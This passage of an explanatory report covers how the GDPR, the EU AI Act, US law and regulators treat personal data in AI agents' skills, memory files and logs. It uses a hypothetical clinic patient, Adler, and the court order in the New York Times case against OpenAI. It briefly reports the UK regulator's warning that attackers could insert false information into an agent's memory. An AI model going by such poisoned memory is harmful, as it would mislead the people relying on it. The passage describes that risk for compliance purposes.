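If the shared skill contains personal data and the partner clinic decides how to use it, the partner becomes a controller with its own duties. The original clinic remains responsible for having shared it. In the opinion's discussion of unlawfully trained models, the EDPB says that an organisation deploying another's model should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, with more detailed checks where the risks are greater. A clinic that installs another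 clinic's skill could reasonably make the same checks.

When the original clinic erases Adler's data at her request, Article 19 requires it to tell every organisation that received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks, the clinic must also tell her which organisations those were. If the clinic had made the skill public, Article 17(2) would require it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that she wants copies erased.

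The clinic therefore needs a record of who received the skill and which version each recipient has. A skill file does not provide that record by itself.

Adler also has a right to know about recipients from the start. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller must tell people who will receive their data even if the recipient cannot identify them. This duty depends on whether the data are personal for the controller when it collects them. The clinic could not leave a recipient out of its privacy notice just because that recipient sees only placeholders.

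If the partner's copy really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use, even if the clinic broke the law in making the skill. The EDPB warns that asserting anonymity is not enough.

### Duties to keep logs

Other laws require companies to keep records. The EU's AI Act, for example, has logging rules for high-risk systems, a category defined mainly by use. The category includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but probably not an agent that schedules physiotherapy.

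Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can monitor it and identify risks. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation using the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can make exceptions to both retention duties.

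These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

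Deleting all logs after 30 days would be too soon for a high-risk system, but keeping them longer conflicts with the GDPR less than it appears to. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of relevant events, which need not include everything the agent read. A log could show that the agent opened file 114 and booked a morning slot without mentioning dialysis. The GDPR also lets a company refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep. But keeping a log for safety checks does not automatically allow the company to use it for learning, because making skills from it is a different purpose.

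### A court order that overrode deletion

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced from its articles. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase.

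OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The company said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu products or business customers with zero-retention agreements. For everyone else, deleting a chat removed it from view, but OpenAI kept a separate copy.

OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, as the court confirmed in October, but the company had to keep data it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million older ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

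For European users, the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so the US order did not qualify. A separate exception for defending legal claims might have applied. A company can reduce the effect of a preservation order by never storing the data.

### What regulators have done about agents

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The ICO, the country's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026 that it describes as "early thoughts". Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the ICO's report sets out no detailed safeguards. The ICO did say that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, as Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* explains. The ICO also warned that attackers could insert false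 information into an agent's memory and that a system holding a lot of personal data may be a more attractive target. The AEPD's guide, published a month later, gives far more practical advice on memory.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could access. The companies dropped those plans after the regulator told them that such training would break the GDPR. Several also committed not to train on health data or other specially protected information. The regulator named no companies and announced no fines.

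The statement recognises the problem Adler faces. When someone connects an agent to their email, the people who write to them are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages. But the statement covers only training, so it doesn't apply when an agent saves a friend's message in a memory file without changing any weights. The GDPR may still apply to the company that stores the file. The Data Protection Commission says it will continue to examine other risks from agents, and it expects more cases involving them (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

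### Providers' terms on retention and training

Providers' terms determine how much data is available for training. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on chats and Claude Code sessions if users allowed it. It keeps the data of users who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. If a user agrees, Claude Code might therefore delete its transcript from their computer after a month while Anthropic still holds a copy. The change did not apply to Anthropic's business products or to developers using its API.

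OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data by default since March 2023. Agent sessions can have different retention rules from ordinary chats. When OpenAI launched Operator, an early web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said it might keep deleted Operator sessions, including screenshots, for up to 90 days, three times as long as deleted ChatGPT conversations.

A provider that trains on a customer's sessions for its own benefit goes beyond the role of a processor. The AEPD expects the company using the agent to find out about such uses and check that they are lawful. If the clinic's receptionist used a personal account for bookings, the clinic could lose control over whether Adler's log became training data.

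### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, would cover most clinics like Adler's, but it gives patients no general right to have records erased. HIPAA stops covering data if the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier and does not know that the remaining data could identify someone, or if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. A general rule about dialysis and evening slots could pass this test more easily than the European one.

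California gives consumers the right to have their personal information deleted and requires businesses to pass deletion requests on to their service providers. Since 2025, the state's privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The law exempts medical information that HIPAA covers, so it would probably not help Adler.

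The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete both data and the products derived from them. In 2021, it required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy the facial recognition models and algorithms the company had developed from users' photos and videos. The commission had accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos.
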